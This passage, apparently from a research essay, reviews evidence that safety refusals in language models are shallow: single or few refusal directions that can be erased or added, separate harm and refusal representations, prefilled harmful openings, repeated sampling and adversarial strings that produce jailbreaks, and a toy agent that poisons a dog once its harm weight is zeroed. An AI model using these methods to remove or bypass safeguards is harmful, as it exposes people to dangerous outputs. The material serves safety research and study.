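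If we raise $\tau$ to 100, the network answers every request, including the ones about poison, but the scores are still 72, 8 and 72. Anyone who reads them off the activations can still tell which requests are dangerous. Returning $\tau$ to 40 restores all the refusals, including the one about the brake cable, which resembles nothing in the training examples. So $h$ determines how far the refusals extend, and $\tau$ determines how easily someone can switch them off.

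The badly trained detector, which compared poisonings with birthday poems, mostly learned to detect chemistry. Its threshold was 80.5 and its highest score was 153, so raising the threshold to 200 ends all its refusals too. An engineer who knows only that one number controls the refusals therefore can't tell which of the two detectors he has. To find out, he has to keep the original threshold and test the detector on a harmful request that doesn't involve chemistry, such as one about brake cables.

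Real chat models have something like this structure. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) identifies separate harm and refusal directions, which are the nearest counterparts of $h$ and $\tau$. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request could make the model refuse it. The researchers then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", so the refusal direction made the model more inclined to refuse without making it judge the request harmful. Zhao and colleagues also report that the harm judgement survives fine-tuning that makes a model accept harmful instructions.

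The correspondence is imperfect because the harm directions differed somewhat between kinds of risk, while the refusal directions were more alike. A real model may therefore have several harm scores feeding into one switch. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also caution that the idea that safety training changes outputs more than representations is still a hypothesis about particular models and interventions.

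### A harm score in the choice of plans

A network could use its harm score for much more than refusing. Suppose that a neighbour's dog barks all night, and an AI agent has to stop the noise. It rates each plan by

$$v = a - rh - \lambda h$$

Here $a$ is how well the plan would work if nobody interfered, and $h$ is the harm it would do. $r$ is how much trouble the harm would cause the agent's user, for example because the neighbour calls the police. $\lambda$ is how strongly the agent avoids harm for its own sake. Poisoning the dog has $a = 10$ and $h = 9$. Talking to the neighbour has $a = 6$ and earplugs have $a = 4$, both with $h = 0$. In this example $\lambda$ is 1, and $r$ is 0.8 if the neighbour would probably find out and 0.1 if he probably wouldn't.

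| Agent | Neighbour finds out? | Poison | Talk | Earplugs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Probably | −6.2 | 6 | 4 | Talk |
| Unaltered | Probably not | 0.1 | 6 | 4 | Talk |
| $\lambda$ set to 0 | Probably | 2.8 | 6 | 4 | Talk |
| $\lambda$ set to 0 | Probably not | 9.1 | 6 | 4 | Poison |
| $h$ erased | Probably | 10 | 6 | 4 | Poison |

Erasing the harm score makes the agent worse at its job, because an agent whose plans involve people needs to know what hurts them. Without the score, it no longer foresees police involvement, so it rates the poisoning at 10 when the true value to its user is 2.8.

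Setting $\lambda$ to 0, by contrast, leaves the agent's foresight intact but stops it from minding the harm. The agent still behaves well whenever the neighbour is likely to notice, so a test in which bad behaviour has consequences would not reveal the change. Its concept of harm is very thoroughly integrated with its planning, but its concern about harm still depends on one number.

Removing a model's concern about harm would take more work if the concern came from thousands of separate habits rather than a single $\lambda$. Someone would have to find every habit, or find a dataset that trains against them all at once. But this extra work need not make the model less capable. The model would lose ability only if the same computation produced both the ability and the concern. For example, a model might infer what a user wants partly by inferring what would be good for them. A developer who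 trained away its concern for the user's welfare might then get an assistant that misreads requests. Values involved in being helpful probably share more computation with the model's abilities than refusals do.

The two toy models also differ in that the threshold can only permit or forbid, while the agent can choose a milder plan that still completes the task. Li and Zhao argue that agents need this second kind of restraint. An agent should usually do its task with no more authority than the user has granted, for example by using a tool that can reach one folder rather than the whole account. They think training can't teach this restraint, because the text an agent reads doesn't contain the limits of its authority. That seems too strong, since instructions often state what an agent may do, and the agent can ask when they don't.

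### The detachability argument

The experiments on refusal suggest an argument against the optimists:

1. If a model's values were integrated with its capabilities, removing the values would damage the capabilities.
2. Removing a model's refusals does little damage to its capabilities.
3. Removing its refusals removes its values.
4. Therefore its values are not integrated with its capabilities, and there is no reason to expect them to generalize together.

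In an online discussion of Millidge's claim that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, one commenter called the claim untrue in practice, since jailbroken models don't suddenly become useless. A defender replied that the claim never implied they would. He took the claim to mean that human values are easier to learn than the skill of achieving things in the world, so a developer gets more alignment for less work. He added that many jailbreaks involve people misusing a model, not the model going wrong by itself.

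The defender was right that the objection didn't address his claim, although "more for less work" is a strange meaning for "generalizes further". A better reply is that a small switch can control a deep system. For example, the ease of turning off a car's ignition isn't evidence of how well the engine runs on unfamiliar roads.

Arditi's results make step 2 the best supported. We would also expect step 2 if refusals came from a threshold on a harm score, because such refusals use the model's general understanding, but little else depends on them. Ordinary capability tests seldom require a model to care about anybody, though, so they could miss the kind of loss that the misread requests would reveal.

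Step 3 fails if values include the concepts behind the refusals, because the model's harm judgements in Zhao's study remained after its refusals had changed. It also fails if values include honesty or concern for the user, which a model can have without ever refusing. Removing refusals breaks one link between a concept and an action, which is a serious loss but doesn't establish what happens to the rest of the model's values.

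Step 1 confuses a concept with the weight a model gives it. In the planning example, removing the agent's concept of harm damaged its abilities, but removing its concern about harm did not. The word "integrated" in step 1 describes the concept, but the experiments remove something closer to the concern. So the conclusion doesn't follow, even if refusals are as detachable as they seem.

A narrower conclusion does follow, which is that a model's abilities don't protect its refusals from further training. That training can remove a refusal without making the model less skilled, however well the model understands what is wrong with the request.

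### How cheaply other habits change

According to Step 1, a behaviour that is easy to switch has no deep connection to a model's knowledge. If that were true, only superficial behaviours should be easy to switch. Researchers can test this prediction outside safety by trying the same methods on a habit like answering in English or a skill like adding.

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, did roughly this with single neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the activations, and Liu increased how much was added until the behaviour changed or the text became incoherent. In a model with 4 billion weights, one neuron switched the model's answers from English to Chinese on all 12 prompts. In a different model, another neuron made the model give $a \times b$ when asked for $a + b$. A third made a model answer every simple sum with "mathematically impossible".

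Liu puts these changes on a common scale, the cosine of the angle between the altered activation and the neuron's direction:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}}$$

Here $g$ is the size of the addition relative to the activation it is added to. Language and arithmetic flipped at a cosine of about 0.3, which corresponds to an addition about 31% the size of the activation. Refusal reached half its full change at about 0.45, or an addition of about 50%. By this measure, changing refusal takes a somewhat larger addition than changing the language. The exact ratio means little because the comparison covers only a handful of neurons that Liu selected because they worked, but there is no sign here that refusal is unusually easy to change.

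The arithmetic neuron is an especially clear problem for step 1, because a model can have a real grasp of addition even if one neuron can make it multiply.

Other work on language supports this, with some disagreement about how concentrated the control is. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) steers the language of a model's output by activating groups of language-specific neurons, though the fluency of the results is uncertain. This is consistent with the failure elsewhere to find a single controlling neuron, since a group of neurons can have an effect that none of them has alone. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) describes a model's default language as an initial commitment, made before the content of the answer becomes the main influence on the output. Refusals also come at the start of an answer, and early commitment seems to be a normal way for these models to handle a choice that affects everything after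 it.

Broad habits also take little training to instill. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model only on poems paired with their titles. The model also wrote recipes and biographies on request. An automated judge preferred its answers to those of a conventionally trained assistant 22.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the base model. A rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Training on chess games had no such effect.

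Hewitt and colleagues then replaced fine-tuning with three hand-written rules that adjust a base model's probabilities: make the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, discourage repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. The base model with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons. A few simple rules can bring out a good part of instruction following, even though it is one of the most general dispositions an assistant has and draws on nearly everything the model knows.

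Many behaviors of language models are easy to change, so finding that refusals are too should only slightly change our opinion of how deep they are. But developers want users to be able to change the language a model responds in, and they want refusals to withstand attempts to remove them. Being easy to change is therefore harmless in a language setting but can be a security failure in a safeguard, even if it tells us little about how values generalize.

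The table shows how each sense of shallowness, if it were true of a trained value, would affect the four premises of the shared-representation argument.

| Sense | 1. Pretraining builds value concepts | 2. Post-training ties behaviour to them | 3. Behaviour extends as far as the concept | 4. Concepts improve with capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | Unaffected | Weakened: the tie works mainly at the start of an answer | Can hold across topics, but fails once an answer has started the wrong way | Unaffected |
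| Dimensional | Unaffected | Unaffected: one direction can carry the tie | Depends on what feeds the direction | Unaffected |
| Detachable | Unaffected | The tie can be real but is easy to cut | Holds while the tie is in place | Unaffected, but better concepts don't protect the tie |
| Cue-bound | Unaffected: the concept may exist unused | False for this behaviour, which is tied to the cue | Doesn't apply, because the concept doesn't govern the behaviour | The improvement never reaches the behaviour |
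| Motivational | Unaffected | False in the sense optimists need: the concept only informs some other aim | Good behaviour extends only as far as that aim favours it | Better concepts serve the other aim just as well |

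## Refusal as a single direction in the model's activations

Refusal is dimensionally shallow if it depends on only a few directions in a model's activations. The best-known evidence that it is comes from Arditi and colleagues, who switched off refusal in 13 chat models by erasing one direction in each. Adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless requests. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had up to 72 billion weights. Later work has found that several directions can control refusal.

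### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues gave each model 128 harmful requests, such as one for a phishing scam, and 128 harmless ones, such as a question about how much sleep people need. They recorded the activations near the end of each prompt, just before the model would start its answer, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} x(p)$$

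Here $H$ is the set of harmful requests, $S$ is the set of harmless ones, and $x(p)$ is the list of activations for request $p$ at a particular layer.

Suppose a network has only two numbers per token. Two harmful requests give (6, 5) and (8, 7), and two harmless ones give (3, 1) and (5, 3). The averages are (7, 6) and (4, 2), so their difference $r$ is (3, 4). Dividing $r$ by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful request has a projection of 7 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 9 onto this direction, and the average harmless one has a projection of 4.

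Erasing the direction means subtracting 9 × (0.6, 0.8) from the harmful average and 4 × (0.6, 0.8) from the harmless one. Both end up at (1.6, −1.2), so on average the later layers can no longer distinguish the two kinds of request. Adding $r$ to the harmless average gives (7, 6), which is the harmful average.

This arithmetic works for any two groups of texts, so it doesn't reveal what the direction represents. It could represent harm, alarming vocabulary, an inclination to refuse or some mixture of these. A real network also yields a different candidate for each layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that best controlled refusals on a separate set of requests. They excluded candidates that disrupted answers to harmless requests, and candidates from the last layers, where a direction might represent little more than the word "sorry".

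### Erasing it and adding it

The main test used 100 harmful requests from another collection, in ten categories including malware, fraud, harassment and invasion of privacy. Erasing the direction in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reduced the share of answers with a stock refusal from 95% to 1%. The share that a second model judged safe fell from 97% to 15%.

The two final figures differ because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one altered model politely explained that it is round. Another responded to a request for a bomb with a recipe based on baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which is roughly how people make bath bombs.

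Adding the direction had the opposite effect and made Gemma 7B refuse to list verbs in the present continuous, on the grounds that doing so would be "illegal and unethical". Anyone with a model's weights can permanently erase the direction.

One direction controls refusals on many topics. If safety training had taught a separate rule for each kind of harm, we would expect refusals about malware and harassment to need separate edits. The result suggests that refusals for many kinds of harm depend on one shared decision, which mildly supports premise 3, that behaviour extends as far as the concept governing it. It also means that one edit can disable all of these refusals.

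The direction doesn't simply control whether the model can write the words of a refusal. The altered Llama 3 model could still write "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when the researchers asked it to repeat the sentence.

Some models could still be instructed to behave safely after the erasure. Arditi and colleagues tried 12 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, on altered versions of two models. With Qwen 7B, harmful requests succeeded 77% of the time on average, and the wording of the system prompt made little difference. With Llama 2 7B, the average was only 30%, and the rate varied widely from prompt to prompt. Llama 2's default instructions, which tell the model to avoid harmful content, reduced the success rate substantially. The altered Llama 2 could evidently still recognise harmful content and avoid it when told to.

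### The effect on capabilities

On five tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic, erasing the direction lowered scores by less than 1% on average, and most of the changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The largest Llama 3 model fell from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. Qwen 7B had the largest drop on that test, at 6.3 percentage points.

A sixth test, TruthfulQA, gave a different result. Its questions invite common misconceptions, and all 13 models did worse on it after the erasure, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. One question was why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 model replied that there was no conclusive evidence of alien ships, while the altered one offered possible reasons for the cover-up, such as the fear of panic. The direction therefore seems to be involved in contradicting users as well as refusing their requests.

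Part of this side effect was avoidable. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for better directions in seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Their algorithm adjusted a direction step by step, rather than comparing averages, until it controlled refusals while changing harmless answers as little as possible. Erasing these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less, on average, than erasing directions found by Arditi's method. In the largest model, the loss shrank from 7.5 points to 2.9. Some of the lost truthfulness was therefore separate from refusal, and Arditi's method had removed both.

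### Several directions

The same search turned up many directions that control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues describe them as a cone:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The $b_i$ are $N$ directions at right angles to one another, and the cone contains every mixture of them in non-negative amounts. When $N = 3$, the $b_i$ are like the three edges that meet at a bottom corner of a room, and the cone is every direction that points from that corner into the room.

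They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The extra dimensions were less reliable, as more of the sampled mixtures failed to stop refusals when the cones grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations contain more numbers and so have more room for separate directions.

Directions at right angles to each other can still be part of one mechanism, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one direction often weakened another in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that did not affect each other this way at any layer, and found several, although each controlled refusals less well than the one before. In a small Gemma model, erasing more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and erasing four or more stopped more than erasing Arditi's single direction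 did.

Erasing one direction can be enough to stop a refusal even if several directions contribute to it. Suppose a model refuses when two signals add up to more than 10, and each is at 6. The sum is 12, so the model refuses. Removing either signal leaves 6, so it doesn't. Arditi's result shows that one direction is necessary for most refusals, not that it is the only one involved.

The number of separate mechanisms remains uncertain. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions toward the same sample answers, which they had produced with Arditi's method, so some of the directions may be variants of one another. The exact number hardly matters for the detachability argument, because five dimensions are a tiny part of the 5,120 numbers in each list of activations in the study's largest Qwen model.

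### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

In Arditi and colleagues' data, the model refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so subtracting one set's average activations from the other's couldn't separate harm from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* avoids this problem by adding harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused.

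Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer lay near the harmful ones it refused. By the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse, and the same request lay near the harmless ones that the model answered. The models also refused far fewer harmful requests when Zhao and colleagues left out the closing markers, which is further evidence that the decision often forms at those markers.

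The harm direction and the refusal direction overlap little. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found an angle of about 84° between them (a cosine of about 0.1).

In their test with a question about harm, adding the harm direction changed a model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Subtracting the direction from a request about making a bomb made the model answer that the request could not cause harm. This is good evidence that the direction represents harm. If it merely encouraged refusals, adding it should have made the model less likely to say "Certainly".

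The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Adding the direction left the answer at "No" for a request about baking a cake, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as an unchanged judgement. But adding it to the request about the bomb also produced "No". The direction seems to push the model toward "No" regardless of how it judges the request, so the answer about the cake doesn't show whether that judgement changed.

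In an online discussion of the work, a reader asked whether the direction really represents declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues conceded that it may be something shallower that directly triggers words with a negative meaning. Since Arditi's altered model could still produce the sentence about bombs on request, perhaps the direction is best understood as an inclination to respond negatively.

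The harm signal can stay high even when a jailbreak stops the model from refusing, so Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector that needs no separate model. On prompts that try to persuade Qwen2 to help with something harmful, the detector's accuracy was 75%, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model Meta trained to detect unsafe content.

Even so, the detector was wrong about a quarter of these prompts, and attacks can also disrupt recognition. *HARC* (2026), a later study that extracts the same two directions, reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the answer begins. It also presents a training method that couples the directions more tightly, both in the prompt and during the answer, and reports better safety with no loss of general capability. The method aims to resist hostile prompts and doesn't address people who edit or retrain the model. If it works as reported, the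 weak coupling in existing models results from their training, and developers can strengthen it.

These experiments support the optimists on premise 1, because the models have a representation of harm that is distinct from refusal and can remain when refusal is removed. They also give some support to premise 2, because adding the harm direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so the representation of harm affects what they do. But this effect depends on a small part of the activations, and when something interrupts it, representing a request as harmful often doesn't change the answer.

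Unusual input alone can break the connection, without any access to the network's internals. Wollschläger and colleagues used an algorithm to find strings of text that weakened one of their independent refusal directions, and adding these strings to harmful requests produced jailbreaks 36% of the time. Because a deliberate search produced these strings, they are weak evidence of how often ordinary novel situations would have the same effect.

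### Before safety training

The representation behind these refusals seems to exist before a model learns to refuse. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal directions from four chat models and measured them in the corresponding base models. Harmful requests had high projections onto the directions and harmless ones had low projections, much as in the chat models. The researchers concluded that safety training repurposes a direction the model already learned in pretraining.

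They describe base models as not refusing harmful requests, so the direction probably has a different role in those models. It may represent harm, or the kinds of text in which harmful requests appear. Zhao and colleagues studied only post-trained models, so their experiments don't show whether models already represent harm and an inclination to refuse separately after pretraining.

A more recent comparison suggests that post-training changes the direction considerably. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train each of three base models, with 8 or 9 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests. They then extracted a refusal direction from each version. In all three families, the trained models' directions differed from the base model's and from one another. They cite a 2025 study by Du and colleagues, which also found that post-training changed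 the refusal direction, though it left the model's representations of knowledge in place.

The two results are compatible. Arditi and colleagues asked whether the chat model's direction also separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked whether the best direction is the same in both models. A direction can rotate quite far and still separate the two kinds of request, as Tsatsos's harm probes did after rotations of up to 35°. Pretraining thus supplies a distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and post-training teaches the model to refuse based on it. This is close to premise 2, except that post-training also changes some of what it uses from pretraining.

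The line between the stages is also less clear in newer models. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the base version of Qwen3-8B already refused 17% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Its pretraining text may have contained conversations with AI assistants, which could have taught it something about refusals before any safety training.

### Where training puts refusal in the network

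*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, a 2026 conference paper by Li and Kim, proposes that safety training teaches a model to sort requests into ones to fulfil and ones to refuse. If the task is that simple, a small number of the network's components should be enough to do it. The paper divides a model's units into those that matter mainly for safety, those that matter mainly for usefulness, those that matter for both, and those that are redundant. When Li and Kim froze certain safety units during later fine-tuning, the model learned new tasks and kept its safety behaviour. Safety and usefulness still share some units, even if most of a model's skill survives without refusals.

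Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the relevant weights by copying parts of a safety-trained model into a model with the same architecture but no safety training. They did this with two pairs of models. They tested each hybrid on 30 prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered, so a perfect transfer would produce 30 refusals.

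In the first pair, copying all the attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10 refusals on three sets of prompts, while copying the weights of the MLPs, the other part of each layer, produced 19, 17 and 27. In the second pair, the counts were 5, 0 and 0 for attention and 21, 4 and 17 for the MLPs. A difference in size limits what the comparison can show. The MLPs in these architectures have more than four times as many weights as the attention parts, so copying them transplants much more of the safer model.

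When Zong and colleagues added the MLPs in blocks of four layers, always choosing the block that restored the most refusals, they picked layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches. But refusal was not simply stored there, because in five of the six searches adding more blocks sometimes reduced the number of refusals, and an incomplete set of blocks could outperform the full set. In the second pair, copying the first, middle or last five layers, including attention, never produced more than one refusal out of 30. Copying the whole first half of the network produced 18 refusals on one set of prompts but only 2 on another. So although a few dimensions may be enough to switch refusal off, creating it takes a larger set of weights working together.

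In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the parts of the model that most affected the output were in late layers. This needn't contradict the transplants, because training might change a middle layer in a way that takes effect much later in the model. Nguyen and colleagues also found that strengthening the refusal direction usually worked better in the layers where it was most prominent than in the layers that most affected the output. In one version of Gemma, the first approach reduced successful jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points and the second by 5.8. They interpret the first group of layers as recognising a harmful request and the second as carrying out the refusal.

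The three training methods in this study were ordinary demonstrations, demonstrations that include reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful, and preference pairs. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of harmful prompts that the trained model answered unsafely, and the second is the percentage of harmless but alarming prompts that it refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
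|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| Demonstrations | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| Preference pairs | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

After training on ordinary demonstrations, all three models refused a large share of harmless prompts because they sounded dangerous, so their refusals depended partly on surface cues. Adding reasoning to the demonstrations made the models safer and reduced these mistakes, most of all in Gemma. Within each family, the models started from the same base model and the same value concepts, so the training method must have affected how closely refusals followed actual harm. But the models trained with reasoning still gave unsafe answers to between 37% and 45% of the prompts in a harder set of jailbreaks.

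Training with reasoning also changed how refusal was distributed inside the network. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction peaked in the later-middle layers after training on ordinary demonstrations or preference pairs, but grew gradually from layer to layer after training with reasoning. In Gemma, those two methods spread the causal influence almost evenly over the components examined, while training with reasoning produced a more uneven pattern. How concentrated refusal is in a few parts of the network therefore depends on how the model was trained.

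Nguyen and colleagues cite other studies that trace refusal to 50 attention heads, 5% of neurons, or a single neuron. These counts measure how few parts someone has to change in a particular model, and a different training method might have produced a different count.

These comparisons warrant caution because the preference training used a different number of prompts from the other methods, all the models were of similar size, and the safety dataset was small by the standards of commercial developers. When the researchers ran one model twice on the same 256 harmless prompts, 18 of its responses changed from refusal to compliance.

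### Honesty and care

Refusal is unusually convenient to study this way. It is close to a yes-or-no decision, it usually happens at one point in a conversation, and researchers can easily collect prompts that call for refusal and prompts that don't. Honesty, by contrast, is relevant to almost every sentence a model writes. Caring for users might mean comforting one person and contradicting another, so a direction averaged over caring answers might represent little more than a warm tone. Researchers have even found directions for whole personas, but finding a direction for honesty or care would not settle what it represents or how widely it applies.

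TruthfulQA is the closest these experiments come to testing honesty. If the models' truthfulness had depended on the refusal direction, erasing that direction should have lowered their scores sharply. The original models scored between 42 and 62, and the average loss was about 3 points, so they stayed mostly truthful. A better choice of direction might have avoided part of that loss. But TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats misconceptions, and a model could do well on it and still flatter or deceive its users.

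There is also some reason to expect care to be less superficial than refusal. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* found that a simple change to the model's output layer could not reproduce all of alignment, and it links the remaining part to reasoning and the use of context. Working out what would be good for a particular person requires both. The study did not measure care, so this evidence is only suggestive.

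The altered models' answers are stronger evidence against the view that AI values generalize. After Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction in the largest Llama 3 model, it wrote a cheerful blog post arguing that a little stalking is harmless, and a blackmail letter with a deadline. If the model had some concern for the victims beyond its tendency to refuse, we might expect it to add a warning or write a weak letter. In the smaller Llama 3 model, 85% of the answers to harmful requests were unsafe after the erasure, so it seems that little besides refusal was protecting other people.

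But the researchers erased the direction at every layer and every token, not only where the model decides whether to refuse. If the direction also carried a more general reluctance to hurt people, the erasure would have removed that too, like setting the weight on harm to zero in the example of the agent and the barking dog. The blog post's results don't show whether the model never had this reluctance or lost it through the erasure. It would be more informative to leave the direction intact, give the model tasks that nobody would refuse, such as planning a week of work for a user who is plainly exhausted, and see whether it takes the user's interests into account.

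## Safety training concentrated in the first output tokens

Refusal is shallow in token position as well as in dimension. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* introduces the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that changes a base model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to produce a basic refusal.

### Comparing a model with its base

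Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models. They took 330 harmful instructions and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer to each. They then gave the chat model and the base model the same instruction and the same first part of the harmful answer, and compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to the next token:

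$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before token $k$, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions become more different.

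Suppose a base model opens with a refusal 30% of the time and its chat version 99% of the time. If refusing and complying are the only two options, the divergence at the first token is 1.14. In the middle of a harmful answer, the base model might switch to refusing 1% of the time and the chat model 2%, which gives a divergence of only 0.004.

For both pairs of models, the measured divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* that the divergence for Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within twenty tokens.

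Some of this decline is unrelated to safety. Bach and colleagues also counted the tokens that the base model favours more than the chat model does. The count fell from 45 to 35 over the first fifteen or so positions when the context was harmful, but it also fell from 30 to 25 when the context was harmless. Qi and colleagues cite a study by Lin and colleagues that found the same decline in ordinary answers. Once an answer is under way, its text largely determines what should come next, so a base model and a chat model tend to predict the same tokens.

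Because of this, a base model can look safe if someone else writes the first words of its answer. The table shows the percentage of the 330 instructions that each base model answered harmfully, as judged by GPT-4.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The chat versions began with one of a few such stock phrases about 96% of the time. The base models had evidently learned how to continue a refusal during pretraining, so safety training had to add little more than the opening. This fits premise 2 of the shared-representation argument, that post-training uses what pretraining built. But it is weak evidence that the concept of harm is involved, because people who write "I cannot" rarely go on to do what they said they couldn't, whether or not it is harmful.

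Answers that begin compliantly also tend to continue that way. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama 2 chat model completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with forty tokens. More recent models have the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that 25 tokens were enough to reduce refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

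### What an average safety score hides

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests at the first token with probability 0.99. If it does begin to comply, it turns back with probability 0.02. The probability of a completed harmful answer is

$$0.01 \times 0.98 = 0.0098,$$

so a test with 1,000 harmful requests would find about ten harmful answers, for a safety score of 99%. Now take a second model that opens in the same way but turns back with probability 0.9. It would give about one harmful answer and score 99.9%. The two look almost equally safe, and the score would stay between 99% and 100% whatever the chance of turning back, because 99% of the answers never get past the refusal.

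| Probability of a harmful answer | Turns back 2% of the time | Turns back 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful request, asked once | 1% | 0.1% |
| Same request asked 100 times, at least one harmful answer | 63% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar request that the model refuses at first only half the time | 49% | 5% |
| Answer that has already begun compliantly | 98% | 10% |

The average score is a good measure of how often a single, ordinary request will get a harmful answer, but it is almost no guide to the other three rows. The unfamiliar request matters most for the debate about generalization, because the worry is that a model will meet situations where the opening it was trained to give is no longer reliable. Most of its remaining protection is then the chance that it stops partway through a harmful answer.

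Real models are less extreme than the first model in this example. Even after forty tokens of a harmful answer, 43% of the Llama 2 chat model's completions scored below GPT-4's highest harmfulness rating, the threshold for counting a completion as harmful. But the second row of the table has a real counterpart. By sampling repeatedly under different settings, Qi and colleagues got the same model to give harmful answers to 54.9% of the instructions, although it had given none under its default settings.

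### Why training changes the opening most

Part of the explanation is that demonstrations and reinforcement learning seldom put a model in the middle of a harmful answer. But preference training often does, because the worse answer in each pair may be harmful. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that also covers preference training. It starts from autoregressive consistency, the tendency of language models to continue a text in the way it began. In its idealized form, after some position in an answer, the base model gives each actual next token a probability close to 1.

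Training has little effect on tokens that a model already predicts well. If $z_y$ is the raw score that the network gives to the correct token $y$ before it converts scores into probabilities, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p(y).$$

Training on a refusal pushes up each word's score with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model already gives that word. A base model might give the first word a probability of 0.05, so the push is 0.95. A few words into the refusal, it might give the next word a probability of 0.98, so the push is only 0.02. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, later tokens contribute little throughout training, whether the model is trained on demonstrations or on preference pairs. The later parts of a harmful answer are also predictable once the answer has begun, so training against them changes little.

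Real text is less predictable than the theorem assumes. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers, but levelled off around 0.5. Training therefore affects later tokens less than early ones, but the effect is still far from zero. The theorem explains the direction of this difference better than its size.

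Bach and colleagues argue that the training signal weakens with position itself, because later tokens depend on longer chains of context and early tokens influence everything after them. This is less convincing as a general account, because models learn to finish long proofs and programs, which they would struggle to do if the signal faded so badly with position. The consistency explanation fits this fact, since the late steps of a proof are often hard to predict and so still provide a strong signal.

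If models follow whatever direction the text has taken, a harmful passage should be able to redirect them at any point in an answer, not only at the start. Lyu and colleagues tested this by letting a refusal run for a random number of tokens and then inserting a short harmful passage. Llama 2 and Gemma 2 chat models went on to write harmful text more than 75% of the time. The first tokens seem to matter mainly because they usually set the direction.

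### Teaching a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the alignment of the Llama 2 chat model with 256 recovery examples. Each consists of a harmful instruction $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$ that breaks in abruptly. The training minimizes

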